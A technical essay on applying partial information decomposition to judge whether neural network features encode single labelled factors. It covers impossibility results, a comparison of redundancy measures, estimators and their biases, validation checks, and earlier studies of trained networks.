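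1. Any two of the factors determine the third, so the feature is just a relabelling of the pair (A,B), and equally of (A,D) and (B,D). The factors in each of these pairs are independent. By identity, the redundancy between any two factors is therefore zero, and with non-negative atoms everything in the first two rows of the table, with D in place of C, must be zero too.
2. B and D together determine A, so the group (B,D) can supply the whole bit that A supplies. Identity, applied to A and this group, gives a redundancy of 1 bit. Nothing below {A}{BD} contributes to it, so the atom {A}{BD} is 1 bit. By the same argument, {B}{AD} and {D}{AB} are 1 bit each.
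3. These are three separate atoms, so they add up to 3 bits. The whole feature has only 2 bits, so the remaining atoms must add up to −1.

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter argument that needs only independent identity. Each factor gives 1 bit about the feature. Three 1-bit amounts can't fit into 2 bits without overlapping, and any overlap is redundancy between at least two single factors. But independent identity and relabelling together require all such redundancy to be zero. The original proof also relied on relabelling, though Rauh and colleagues didn't list it as an assumption. Matthias and colleagues prove that the conflict remains for any number of sources above two.

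The example requires only a feature that records both colour and shape, tested against a list that contains colour, shape and "colour differs from shape". The film-review prompts mentioned earlier have the same structure, since the review's sentiment, the claim about it and the truth of the claim are three sensible labels, and any two of them determine the third. If A, B and C were independent fair bits instead, a feature that recorded all three would have 3 bits, enough for each to contribute 1 bit of unique information.

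I_min avoids the contradiction by violating independent identity. On this feature, it assigns 1 bit to {A}{B}{D} and 1 bit to {AB}{AD}{BD}. No atom is negative and the total is right, but I_min counts half of the information as available from each factor alone, even though no two factors share any information.

We can detect the problem without choosing a measure by computing the average degree of redundancy, r̄. Here r̄ = (1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and with non-negative atoms r̄ can exceed 1 only if single factors overlap. If D is left off the list, r̄ falls to 1.

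### Two orders, two answers

The conflict over the chain rule arises with only two factors and doesn't involve identity. Matthias and colleagues proved that the chain rule, non-negative atoms and invariance under relabelling are incompatible. Liardi and colleagues independently found a similar proof that starts from Williams and Beer's three requirements.

Let the factors be two independent fair bits, A and B, and let the feature have two components, A and D, where D is again the XOR of A and B. Suppose we take A first. B gives no information about A, so the two factors have no redundancy about A. Once A is known, it is a constant and gives no information about D, so there is no redundancy about D either, and the total is 0 bits.

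If D comes first, neither factor alone gives any information about it, so the redundancy is again zero. Once D is known, A and B determine each other, so either one reveals the component A. That component still has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the factors share the whole bit and the total is 1 bit. Only the order of the feature's components differs between the two cases.

Liardi and colleagues explain this by saying that redundancy concerns what the sources have in common, which conditioning on part of the target can create or destroy. Mutual information does not have this problem because it involves only one source.

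I_sx satisfies the chain rule only by allowing a factor to share information, or misinformation, about something it has no bearing on. Taking A first gives 0.415 bits and then 0, while taking D first gives −0.585 bits and then 1. Both orders add up to 0.415 bits.

A feature with several dimensions has to be treated as a single target, because analysing its dimensions one at a time can give results that depend on the order. Suppose colour and shape are binary variables, and one neuron fires for red objects while another fires when the two variables have different values. Together the neurons reveal both colour and shape, so their joint activation is a relabelling of the pair, and BROJA gives it 2 bits of unique information and no redundancy. Analysing the second neuron first, and then the first neuron separately for each state of the second, would give 1 bit of redundancy, while the opposite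 order would give none. An orientation stored as a sine and a cosine should likewise be treated as one target.

Even a single neuron can cause this problem if we split its activation into stages. Suppose a neuron stores the pair A and B as 2A + B. The first stage is whether the neuron is active, which is A OR B, and BROJA gives this 0.311 bits of redundancy. The second stage is how strongly the neuron is active. It applies in 75% of cases, where the three remaining levels are equally likely and have 0.252 bits of redundancy, so it adds 0.75 × 0.252 = 0.189 bits. The stages sum to 0.5 bits, but BROJA finds no redundancy in the activation as a whole, so we can't add the stages' atoms, though both stages may be worth studying.

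### Nineteen measures and twenty properties

In their review, Liardi and colleagues check 19 measures against 20 properties. Every measure satisfies self-redundancy, symmetry and invariance under relabelling. None satisfies strong symmetry, which would let the target and the sources change places. BROJA satisfies the most properties, with 16, and I_ccs the fewest, with 5.

Most of the measures discussed so far appear below. "Non-negative" refers to the atoms for two sources.

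| Measure | Non-negative | Independent identity | Chain rule | Blackwell | Continuous | More than two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| MMI | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| BROJA | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| I_dep | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Kolchinsky's | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| I_PM | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
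| I_sx | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| I_ccs | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Only three of the 19 measures keep every atom non-negative with three or more sources: I_min, MMI and the more recent I_RDR. None of the three satisfies independent identity, as the proof about A, B and D implies.

The totals of 16 and 5 don't measure quality. Several properties follow from others, and Liardi and colleagues find that about a quarter of the properties are enough to capture the main differences between the measures. Some properties, such as differentiability, matter for training a network but hardly at all for judging a feature.

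They also used an automatic theorem prover to work out which sets of properties could hold together, given the known theorems. If Williams and Beer's requirements are assumed, only the chain rule must be given up with two sources, which leaves 19 of the 20 properties. With more than two sources, there are three options. The first gives up non-negative atoms and leaves 18 properties. The other two keep non-negative atoms but give up strong symmetry, along with either relabelling, which leaves 17, or both identity properties, which leaves 16.

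I think the result for two sources is too optimistic. One of the 19 properties that are supposedly compatible is target monotonicity, which means that a more detailed target can't have less redundancy. If the feature is the AND of two independent fair bits, A and B, both bits relate to it in the same way, so the Blackwell property requires 0.311 bits of redundancy. If the target also records A and B, target monotonicity still requires at least 0.311 bits. But this new target is equivalent to the pair (A, B), for which independent identity requires zero redundancy. So even with two sources, at least one property besides the chain rule must be dropped. The review includes a theorem behind this conflict, but states it in terms of mechanistic redundancy, which isn't one of the 20 properties. That may be why the prover didn't find the conflict.

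BROJA does not satisfy target monotonicity, so its redundancy can fall when we record an activation in more detail. No change to BROJA could fix this defect and keep both its decision-theoretic basis and its result for the pair.

No existing measure has a full set of compatible properties. Liardi and colleagues take this both as encouragement to design better measures and as a hint that researchers haven't yet discovered all the conflicts. The AND example supports the second interpretation.

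### Ways out

The inventors of the pointwise measures, including Ince, Finn and Lizier, and Makkeh and colleagues, accept negative atoms. Matthias and colleagues think this is reasonable if the negative values have a coherent meaning, such as misinformation, but put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes such a measure.

Matthias and colleagues show that, even with negative atoms allowed, a measure that satisfies the chain rule and is invariant under relabelling must break at least one of two basic requirements. The first is that a factor with no information about the feature shares none with other factors. The second is that two factors which each determine the feature share all of its information. We need the first to identify a clean copy and the second to identify duplicate labels. For judging features, I would give up the chain rule before either of these.

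According to Liardi and colleagues, Chicharro argues instead that redundancy should depend on which variables make up the target, so that a target made of A and B differs from one made of A and D even though each target determines the other. This would preserve both non-negative atoms and independent identity. Matthias and colleagues object that information is a reduction in uncertainty, which can't depend on notation. For example, converting a temperature forecast from Celsius to Fahrenheit shouldn't change how confident someone is in it.

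They also construct a measure that shows what giving up the relabelling requirement can involve. It works through the target's components in the order given, so it has non-negative atoms and satisfies the chain rule. For the target (A,D) it gives 1 bit of unique information from each factor, while for (D,A) it gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Chicharro has in mind a less crude dependence on labels, but his proposal is hard to apply to neurons. A neuron with four activation levels doesn't come with a division into colour and shape, or into colour and "differs". The researcher would have to choose the division, and that choice would determine much of the answer.

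Kolchinsky keeps relabelling and independent identity but gives up the inclusion–exclusion rule. In the example with A, B and D, that rule calculates the information available from single factors as 1 + 1 + 1 bits, minus three pairwise overlaps of zero, plus a triple overlap of zero. The total is 3 bits, although the factors together have only 2.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, try to fix the addition instead. When the target consists of the three variables themselves, they treat {A}{BD}, {B}{AD} and {D}{AB} as linked and leave one out of the total, which gives the correct 2 bits. However, they show that no such partial sum removes the inconsistencies for systems of four or more variables.

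In the later paper *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) argue that the lattice itself is the problem. They build systems from components that each group of sources either determines completely or gives no information about. The meaning of the labels then determines every atom, without any redundancy formula. Two such systems can have identical atoms but different total information, so a measure whose atoms always add up to the total can't match the plain meaning of the labels in both.

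Matthias and colleagues reply to proposals of this kind that the original equations are part of what the words mean. Any information A gives about the feature is either also available from B alone or it isn't. Redundancy and A's unique information should therefore add up to all the information A gives, and if they don't, at least one of them is misnamed. I find this argument persuasive for two factors. With three, the example of A, B and D suggests that the mistake may be sorting information into separate compartments, because the same bit describes both A and the relation between B and D.

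Matthias and colleagues prefer not to require identity of every measure. It concerns a special case, and they argue that a measure can reasonably violate it if, like I_sx, it defines redundancy as the knowledge two observers have in common. This definition is coherent, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether a neuron stores two factors separately.

### Choosing a measure for a feature

Liardi and colleagues advise researchers to start from what they expect of independent sources. If independent sources should make separate contributions, the measure needs independent identity. Researchers then decide whether the atoms should be amounts of information that someone could transmit or use, which can't be negative, or changes in belief, which can. Continuity matters when the data are noisy, and additivity matters when a system contains independent parts whose atoms should add up. Some measures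 work only for discrete variables, and others only for Gaussian ones.

When the feature is the target, we can answer most of these questions using the test features. A copy of A should have unique information from A and nothing else. Non-negative atoms guarantee this when B is independent of A, and ten of the 19 measures have them for two sources. The pair should have unique information from both factors, so we need independent identity, which leaves six measures. Probabilities estimated from activations contain errors, so we also need continuity, which leaves five: BROJA, I_dep, the measure I_red by Harder and colleagues, Goodwell and Kumar's rescaled redundancy, and I_δ, a measure for Gaussian variables by Venkatesh and Schamberg. None of the five gives a full decomposition for more than two sources.

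These criteria don't determine the redundancy of AND. Rescaled redundancy is always zero for independent factors, I_dep gives 0.082 bits, and BROJA and I_red give 0.311 bits. These values include both the minimum and the maximum that the three PID equations allow for non-negative atoms. The Blackwell property would set the redundancy at 0.311 bits, so the question is whether to require that property.

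The review distinguishes sources that are contributors, which together construct the target, from sources that are partial observations of a target that already exists. Some apparent faults of a measure appear only from one of these viewpoints. The Blackwell property suits partial observations well, since it concerns how useful each source is for making decisions about the target. The factors behind a feature seem more like contributors, because the network computes the feature's activation from an input that has some colour and some shape. From that viewpoint, it is reasonable to object that BROJA treats independent factors as if they were correlated. I would still use BROJA as the default, because it is the only one of the five that is also additive and its unique information has a clear meaning. But if the factors are independent and a claim depends on unique information being zero, I_dep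 is useful as a second measure.

For longer lists, comparing one factor with all the others as a group avoids the lattice, but it needs care when some factors determine others. If the list contains A, B and D, and the feature is the pair, each factor has no unique information relative to the other two, because those two determine it. Someone who looked only at unique information might conclude that the feature doesn't encode colour, shape or the difference between them. But once any one factor is known, the other two still add 1 bit about the feature, so the conditional mutual information correctly shows that no single factor on the list accounts for it.

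## Estimating the quantities from network activations

The figures so far came from exact probabilities. For a trained network, a researcher must estimate the quantities using only samples, each with an activation and the labels of the factors. Before choosing an estimator, the researcher has to address the possibility that the true information in an ordinary network is infinite, or has the same value whatever the network has learned.

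### Infinite and constant information

An ordinary network is deterministic, and different inputs almost always give different activations. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) explains that a layer therefore has infinite information about continuous inputs. If the inputs form a finite set, the layer's information about them equals their entropy. For example, a layer that gives 60,000 images 60,000 different activation vectors has log₂ 60,000 = 15.9 bits of information about which image it received, both before and after training.

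Labelled factors have the same problem if a researcher counts exact activation values. If a neuron has a different activation for every image in the dataset, its value identifies the image and therefore all of the image's labels. I(Z;A) then equals H(A) for every labelled factor A, and the neuron appears to encode all of them perfectly.

When the information is infinite, some atoms may still be finite. Milzman and Lyzinski studied targets that are exact functions of two Gaussian sources. Under I_min, the unique information depends on how steeply the target responds to one source compared with the other. For the leaky sum without its noise, Z = A + 0.3B, A has log₂(1/0.3) = 1.737 bits of unique information, the redundancy is 0.062 bits, and only the synergy is infinite.

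In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tried to get finite values by sorting a trained network's activations into bins. Later work showed that this doesn't estimate the network's information, because the network doesn't use the bins. Suppose that Z = A + 0.001B, where A and B are fair bits. B can't be recovered at all from bins of width 0.5, but it can be recovered fully from bins of width 0.0005. If the next layer multiplies Z by 1,000, B can be recovered from the wide bins too, even though a later layer can't add information about the input. Binned values at best measure how the activations cluster.

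Binned estimates still have some use in testing a feature. Binning can't increase I(Z;B|A), so if the true value is positive after binning, B affects the feature. A value of zero shows only that B doesn't move the activation from one bin to another. This guarantee doesn't extend to the individual atoms, because under BROJA, binning the target can increase redundancy and synergy.

### Noise, rounding and random encoders

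One remedy is to add random noise to each activation, as Goldfeld and colleagues did in 2019. The estimate then measures how much information can be read from the feature through that noise, so it depends heavily on the noise level. If Z copies a Gaussian factor with variance 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves 6.64 bits, and every tenfold reduction in the noise adds another 3.32 bits. The estimate also depends on the activation's scale. Multiplying a neuron's output by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes, but it makes noise of a fixed size ten times smaller relative to the activation. It is therefore better to set the noise as a fraction of the feature's spread and to report results for several noise levels.

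Ehrlich and colleagues instead trained networks whose neurons could take only four or eight values. The later layers receive the same rounded values that the researcher analyses, so the information is finite and describes what the network passes on. However, this is a different network from the full-precision model, and its results apply to that model only if the two represent things similarly. Rounding is also awkward for activation functions with no upper limit, such as the common ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. In their larger image classifier, Ehrlich and colleagues rounded only the layers with a bounded function.

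Variational autoencoders avoid the problem because their encoders are already random. Training determines how noisy each latent is, so nobody has to choose a noise level afterwards. This holds only if the researcher analyses random draws of the latent, because its mean is a deterministic function of the input and using it makes the mutual information infinite again. Standard language models and sparse autoencoders have no such noise in their activations.

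With categorical factors and natural data, the network may need no changes. A feature's information about the language of a text can't exceed the entropy of the language label, and everything else that varies between texts acts as noise. The estimator must then treat the samples as draws from a larger population and nearby activations as similar. Otherwise, every activation will again appear to identify the text that produced it.

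### Counting and sampling bias

The available estimators suit different measures and different kinds of data:

| Method | What it estimates | Variables | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Mutual information, I_min, MMI, I_sx | Discrete | Two or more |
| Convex optimisation | BROJA | Discrete, with few values | Two |
| Copulas | BROJA | Continuous single numbers | Two |
| Gaussian formulas | BROJA | Gaussian | Two |
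| Nearest neighbours | I_sx | Continuous | Two or more |
| Matched predictors | Redundancy | Continuous or high-dimensional | Two or more |
| Normalising flows | BROJA | Continuous | Two |

Counting estimates the probability of each combination of values as the share of samples in which it occurs. It takes one pass through the data and assumes nothing about the form of the relationship between the variables. However, it is subject to sampling bias, which closely resembles synergy.

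Suppose that A, B and Z are independent and that each falls into one of 8 equally likely bins. The true information is zero throughout. In 5,000 samples, however, some combinations will occur a little too often by chance, and the estimate treats these accidents as dependence. Estimated mutual information can't be negative, so the accidents don't cancel out on average. For independent variables and N samples, the average error is approximately

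bias ≈ (source values − 1)(target values − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

The bias is 7 × 7 / 6,931 = 0.007 bits for A alone, and the same for B. The pair (A,B) has 64 possible values, so its bias is 63 × 7 / 6,931 = 0.064 bits. Synergy therefore appears to exceed redundancy by 0.049 bits. Under any non-negative measure, at least 78% of the estimated information is synergy, even though A and B carry no information about Z. The estimate of I(Z;B|A) is 0.057 bits, which could be mistaken for evidence that the feature depends on B.

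More data reduces the bias slowly, and getting the pair's bias below 0.001 bits would take about 318,000 samples. Using two bins per variable instead of eight reduces it to 0.0004 bits with the original 5,000 samples, but makes the feature much cruder. The total number of samples can also be misleading. A factor present in 0.1% of cases occurs only about five times in 5,000 samples, and tokens from the same document are not independent. Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* that correlated samples increase the variance of an estimate. When the estimate is made by counting, they also increase the bias, because chance imbalances are larger.

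### Shuffled controls, corrections and intervals

A shuffled control measures the bias. The researcher shuffles the activations among the samples, which preserves the relation between A and B but destroys any relation to Z, and then repeats the estimate. In the example with 8 bins, the shuffled datasets also give about 0.064 bits for the pair, so the original estimate is not evidence of dependence.

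Testing whether I(Z;B|A) is zero requires shuffling B only among samples with the same value of A, because Z may depend on A and A may be correlated with B. If Z is an exact copy of an A with 8 values, Z is constant within each group, so the real and shuffled estimates are both 0, as they should be. Shuffling the activations across the whole dataset would instead give about 0.057 bits, and subtracting this as a correction would leave a meaningless −0.057 bits. For text, shuffling whole documents is safer than shuffling single tokens.

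The number of features matters too. With a significance threshold of 5%, about 500 out of 10,000 clean features would fail by chance.

The bias is roughly proportional to 1/N, so halving the dataset roughly doubles it. Subtracting the half-sample estimate from twice the full-sample estimate therefore removes most of the bias. For the pair in the example, this gives 2 × 0.0636 − 0.1272 = 0. Researchers can use the same method for an atom that has no bias formula, but it works less well where a measure takes a minimum. In AND, A and B give equal information, and the smaller of two noisy estimates is too low on average. The MMI estimate then includes a little unique information that doesn't exist, and this error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem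 for both kinds of data.

A confidence interval centred on a biased estimate can exclude the true value. Over repeated datasets, the estimate of I(Z;B|A) in the example would vary around 0.057 bits with a standard deviation of only 0.004. An interval of two standard deviations either way runs from 0.048 to 0.065 and excludes the true value of zero. The bootstrap, which resamples the original data with replacement, adds the bias a second time, so its estimates centre on about 0.113 bits. If the original estimate is 0.057, subtracting each bootstrap estimate from twice that value gives an interval centred near zero.

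### Solving for BROJA

Most measures for discrete data have a formula, but BROJA requires a search. The researcher first estimates the tables p(z,a) and p(z,b) by counting. A solver then searches the joint distributions Q that match both tables for the one with the lowest I_Q(Z;A|B). For AND, the search has one free parameter, how often A and B are both 1 when Z is 0. When each variable has 8 values, it has 8 × 7 × 7 = 392 free parameters.

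The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. Solvers are therefore reliable for small tables, but any sampling error in the tables carries over into the atoms. For larger datasets, Liang and colleagues developed an approximation called BATCH, in which a neural network represents Q and a normalisation step keeps Q close to the required tables.

Pakman and colleagues extended BROJA to continuous variables. Their method works with single numbers and has four steps:

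1. Replace each value with its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This removes the effect of the variable's units and of any transformation that preserves order.
2. Fit a copula to Z and A, and another to Z and B. A copula is a function that describes how two ranked variables depend on each other. The method tries several families of copula and keeps the pair that fits best after a penalty for complexity.
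3. Let a small neural network choose a third copula, which links A and B at each value of Z. This is the only part of the distribution that BROJA allows to vary.
4. Minimise an upper bound on I_Q(Z;A|B), because the exact value involves an integral with no simple form. A second small network helps to tighten the bound.

The other atoms follow by subtraction. For three Gaussian variables, the estimates agreed very well with the exact values, but this was a favourable test because Pakman and colleagues gave the method copulas of the correct, Gaussian type. They mention that the fitted copulas may have the wrong shape and that the bound may not reach its minimum. Missing the minimum makes unique information look too large. Restricting the third copula to a single family has the same effect, because the search then covers only some of the permitted distributions. The ranking step also assumes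 that ties are rare, which is false for a sparse autoencoder latent that is exactly zero on most inputs.

### Gaussian formulas

If the variables are jointly Gaussian, their correlations are enough to calculate these quantities. The mutual information between a factor and the feature is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. If the feature is also a single number, BROJA gives the same decomposition as MMI, so no search is necessary.

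Sampling bias is tiny in this case because the formula estimates a few correlations instead of 512 probabilities. With 5,000 samples of three independent variables, the bias is about 0.00014 bits for each factor and 0.00029 bits for the pair. The pair's bias is less than a two-hundredth of what counting with 8 bins gives. It equals the sum of the two factors' biases, so it creates no excess synergy.

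A Gaussian formula misses any dependence that correlations don't capture. XOR has no correlation with either factor, so the formula gives it zero information about the factors, separately or together. For AND, the formula is surprisingly accurate, giving 0.292 bits for each factor and 0.792 for both, compared with true values of 0.311 and 0.811. For an exact copy of a fair bit, it gives an infinite value instead of 1 bit.

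If the target is a group of neurons, MMI is no longer equivalent to BROJA and a search is needed again. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, vary only the covariance between the two sources given the target. They repeatedly take a small step that reduces the joint information, then adjust the result to keep the covariance matrix valid. The number of quantities to optimise grows with the square of the number of neurons, not exponentially. To test the method, they repeatedly doubled a small system by joining independent copies, which should double every atom each time. The estimated atoms doubled as expected up to 128 dimensions per variable. The method also came close to the exact BROJA values for simulated spike counts, which aren't Gaussian, though this test used a million samples.

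Their bias correction starts from a known result for the entropy of d Gaussian variables estimated from n samples:

bias ≈ ½ Σ log₂(1 − k/n), summed over k from 1 to d

(The paper omits the ½, but its definition of entropy requires it.) The formula gives the bias of all three mutual informations, but not how to divide it among the four atoms. Venkatesh and colleagues assume that R + U_A + U_B has the same percentage bias as the total. In 100 random draws from each of several 10-dimensional systems, this correction brought the atoms close to their true values, even for small samples. They call it heuristic and say they can't tell how accurate it will be for new kinds of system. To get reasonable estimates from mouse recordings, they first reduced the data from each brain region to ten principal components, the directions of greatest variation.

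Venkatesh and colleagues searched only Gaussian distributions and left open whether a non-Gaussian one could do better. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) proved in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* that none can if each source is jointly Gaussian with the target. Their algorithm, Thin-PID, is more than ten times faster when both sources have over 100 dimensions.

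These methods are all limited to two sources. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives explicit formulas for any number of sources, but uses a different measure, based on conditional independence.

### Nearest neighbours and continuous I_sx

Nearest-neighbour methods use the distances between samples to estimate probability densities, so they need neither bins nor a Gaussian assumption. The standard one for mutual information, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, works as follows:

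1. For each sample, find the distance ε to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is their largest difference in any of the variables.
2. Count the samples whose activation lies within ε (n_Z), and those for which both factors lie within ε (n_AB).
3. Compute ψ(k) + ψ(N) minus the average of ψ(n_Z) + ψ(n_AB). Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits.

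To estimate I_sx for continuous variables, Ehrlich and colleagues make one change to the nearest-neighbour method. They count a sample as near if its activation is close and either factor is close, instead of requiring both factors to be close. This matches the statement "A = a or B = b" on which the measure is based. They recommend setting k, the number of neighbours, to 2, 3 or 4, since a larger k gives steadier estimates but blurs fine detail.

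The estimates converged to the correct values on four constructed examples, more slowly when the information was high. But even the correct values make continuous I_sx unsuitable for judging features. Suppose A and B are independent Gaussian factors, and the target has added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the target copies A, it has 6.644 bits of information in total, but the measure counts 5.525 of them as redundant with B, which is irrelevant. If the target records both factors, it has 6.644 bits of redundancy, 6.644 bits of synergy and no unique information. The same faults were less than half a bit in the discrete version.

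Ehrlich and colleagues have a formula for data that mix discrete and continuous variables, but no estimator for it yet. This gap is serious here because labels are often categories while activations are continuous.

### Matched predictors and normalising flows

Neural estimators can handle high-dimensional sources, such as whole images. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant Information Neural Estimation*, define redundancy through prediction. One model predicts the target from A and a second predicts it from B. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) describes training the two models to minimise their average prediction loss, under the constraint that their outputs are identical. The redundancy is the entropy of the target minus this loss.

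The condition that the models' outputs be equal is very strict. If A and B are independent, every value of A occurs with every value of B, so deterministic models can meet the condition only by making the same prediction for every input. The redundancy is then zero for any feature, including AND, which has 0.311 bits under BROJA. If the models may be random, the method approximates a different redundancy measure, so choosing the type of model also means choosing a definition of redundancy. Training can only make the outputs approximately equal.

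Zhao and colleagues use normalising flows, which are neural networks that transform data reversibly and so lose no information. Their method, Flow-PID, trains one flow for each of the three variables, so that each source and the target become approximately Gaussian together. It then applies Thin-PID. To test it, they distorted Gaussian data with known atoms. With sources of 100 and 60 dimensions and a target of 2, the results were:

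| | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 5.71 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Flow-PID | 4.34 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian method without flows | 1.48 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.13 |

Flow-PID ranks the atoms correctly but misses about a third of the total information and more than half of the synergy. The Gaussian method assigns unique information to the wrong source. In another test, where the target was discrete and all the information was synergistic, Flow-PID recovered 54% of the synergy and BATCH recovered 27%, and both estimated some redundancy where there was none. No reversible transformation can turn a binary variable into a Gaussian one, so binary labels are a poor fit for Flow-PID.

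The estimators can disagree widely on real data. For the audio and text of MOSEI, a collection of opinion videos, Flow-PID's atoms add up to 4.50, but those from the discrete methods add up to 0.48; the true value is unknown. For now, flows seem more useful for finding the dominant atom than for measuring a small leak from a second factor.

Recent work on neural estimators includes *DIPHINE* (2026), which uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to estimate a related decomposition with several targets as well as several sources.

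### Lists of more than two factors

With five sources, the full decomposition has 7,579 atoms and only 31 mutual informations to constrain them. With six, it has over 7.8 million atoms and only 63 mutual informations. Even a perfect estimator would produce too many numbers to interpret. The usual workarounds all have drawbacks.

Analysing factors in pairs takes little compute, since 20 factors make only 190 pairs. But if a feature is the XOR of three independent bits, no pair of those bits carries any information about it, so every pairwise analysis misses the feature's dependence on them.

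Comparing one factor with all the others together avoids this, and the test of a single-factor feature requires that comparison. But there may be too few samples to estimate it by counting. Ten binary factors have 1,024 combinations, so 5,000 samples provide fewer than five per combination on average. A researcher can instead train one model to predict the feature from A and another to predict it from all the factors, then compare their losses on new data. The reduction in loss estimates what the other factors add. The estimate will be too small if the second model fails to learn a real interaction, and too large if the first model hasn't fully learned the relationship between A and the feature.

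Subsampling analyses a few randomly chosen sources and ignores the rest. Ehrlich and colleagues considered using it to estimate how many neurons in a layer are needed together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. They concluded that a subsample gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on this average. It misses interactions among more neurons than it contains, which makes the estimate too low. It may also classify information as synergistic when a single neuron outside the sample carries it, which makes the estimate too high.

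Coarse-graining combines the sources into groups. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if each group has d neurons, the true average lies between the grouped value and d times that value. This range is informative for pairs of neurons, but for groups of 20 the upper limit is 20 times the lower one. Factors can also be grouped, but if colour and texture are combined as "appearance", a feature that records both will seem to encode a single variable.

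*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* suggests scalar summaries such as O-information, which gives the net balance of synergy and redundancy among many variables. Like co-information, it can't measure the amount of each separately.

### Validation on known features

The safest way to judge an estimator is to apply it to features whose encoding is known, under the same conditions as the real features. Ehrlich and colleagues did this for their average number of neurons. It was exactly 1 when each label had its own neuron, as it should be. It was 1.89 for the XOR of two neurons with eight levels each, thresholded to on or off, although neither neuron alone carries any information about the XOR. For the XOR of two binary neurons, I_sx would give only 1.415. Such checks can expose quirks of the measure as well as errors in the estimate.

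For a feature and its factors, a reasonable set of checks is:

1. Run the five test features through the whole procedure, with the same number of samples, bins and noise as the real data, and compare the results with the exact values for those settings.
2. Include a feature that is independent of every factor. Its corrected information should be close to zero, and so should its synergy.
3. Give the factors the frequencies and correlations that they have in the real data. A copy of A must still have I(Z;B|A) = 0, even if B usually agrees with A.
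4. Use realistic activations. One way is to take the real feature's values and reassign them, giving the largest to the samples where a chosen rule such as AND is true. This preserves the many zeros and the long tail that may upset an estimator.
5. Repeat the analysis with half of the samples, different bins and different noise levels. The exact values may change with the bins and the noise, but the verdict on each test feature should not.
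6. Apply an order-preserving transformation, such as taking the exponential of the activation. If the noise or bins are transformed in the same way, the true atoms stay the same, so any change comes from the estimator.
7. Corrupt some of the labels for A at a plausible rate, and measure how much a perfect copy of A then appears to depend on a correlated B.
8. Add a weak dependence on B to a clean copy of A and increase it until the procedure reliably detects it. A real feature that passes the test has then shown only that any dependence on B is probably below this level, and the researcher should report the level in bits.

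## What studies of trained networks have measured

Researchers have applied PID to trained networks since at least 2017, mostly to study how a network spreads or combines information. In most of these studies, the sources are neurons or attention heads, and the target is a label, the next layer or the network's own later activity. Testing whether a feature encodes one variable requires labelled factors as sources and the feature as target. Only one measurement below, from a supplementary analysis, comes close to that arrangement.

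### Neurons as sources and a label as target

Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, tracked hidden neurons during the training of generative models, which learn to produce data resembling their training examples. They found that the neurons first quickly acquired redundant information about the target, then specialised, each acquiring unique information. A neuron can specialise in this sense without being monosemantic. Suppose a label has four equally likely values, written as two binary digits, and each of two neurons records one digit. Each neuron then has 1 bit of unique information about the label, but is active for two of the four classes, which may have nothing in common.

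Tax and colleagues analysed neurons in pairs, which can't reveal information that requires three or more neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues instead took every neuron in a small layer as a separate source, with the correct label as the target and I_sx as the redundancy measure. They summarised the atoms in one figure, called representational complexity:

C = Σ (atom × m) / I(label; all neurons)

Here m is the number of neurons in the smallest group that can supply the atom, so C is the average number of neurons one must observe together to get a piece of information about the label.

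For the two neurons that each record one digit, I_sx gives 0.415 bits of redundancy, 0.585 bits of unique information for each neuron and 0.415 bits of synergy. Only the synergy requires both neurons, so

C = (0.415 + 0.585 + 0.585 + 2 × 0.415) / 2 = 1.21

BROJA finds no synergy in this case and would give a C of 1, while I_min would give 1.5. If each of the four values has its own neuron, C is 1. A binary code for 16 values in four neurons has a C of 1.67, although each digit can still be read from a single neuron. So under I_sx, C depends partly on how densely a layer packs its information.

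Ehrlich and colleagues trained one network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and another on CIFAR10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). The layers they decomposed in full had only five neurons, each with a few discrete activation levels. The digit network averaged 99.9% accuracy on training images and 95.1% on test images over 20 runs. The object network averaged 99.9% and 68.9% over ten runs. In both networks, C fell during training and was lower in later layers. It ended close to 1 in the object network.

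When Ehrlich and colleagues changed the digit network's output from one neuron per digit to a binary code, which has a C of 1.46, C in the hidden layers rose briefly and then fell below that value. The hidden layers therefore weren't simply imitating the output layer. The researchers also tried two other measures, one based on conditional entropies and the other on the dimension of the activation patterns. Both fell at some stage of training, but neither decreased consistently from layer to layer.

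In another control, the training images had random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising. C peaked around epoch 200, as training accuracy rose. It then declined on the training images but stayed much higher on the test images. With the correct labels, C was also higher on test images late in training, though the gap was smaller.

A low C means that the label can be read from single neurons, but those neurons may still encode many classes. For example, a neuron with eight levels could encode the ten digits by using six levels for one digit each and two levels for two digits each. A layer of five identical copies of this neuron would have a C of exactly 1, even though each neuron distinguishes most of the digits.

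The continuous version of I_sx and the averages of Gutknecht and colleagues have since removed some of the practical limits, but the sources are still neurons when either is applied to a network's layers in this way.

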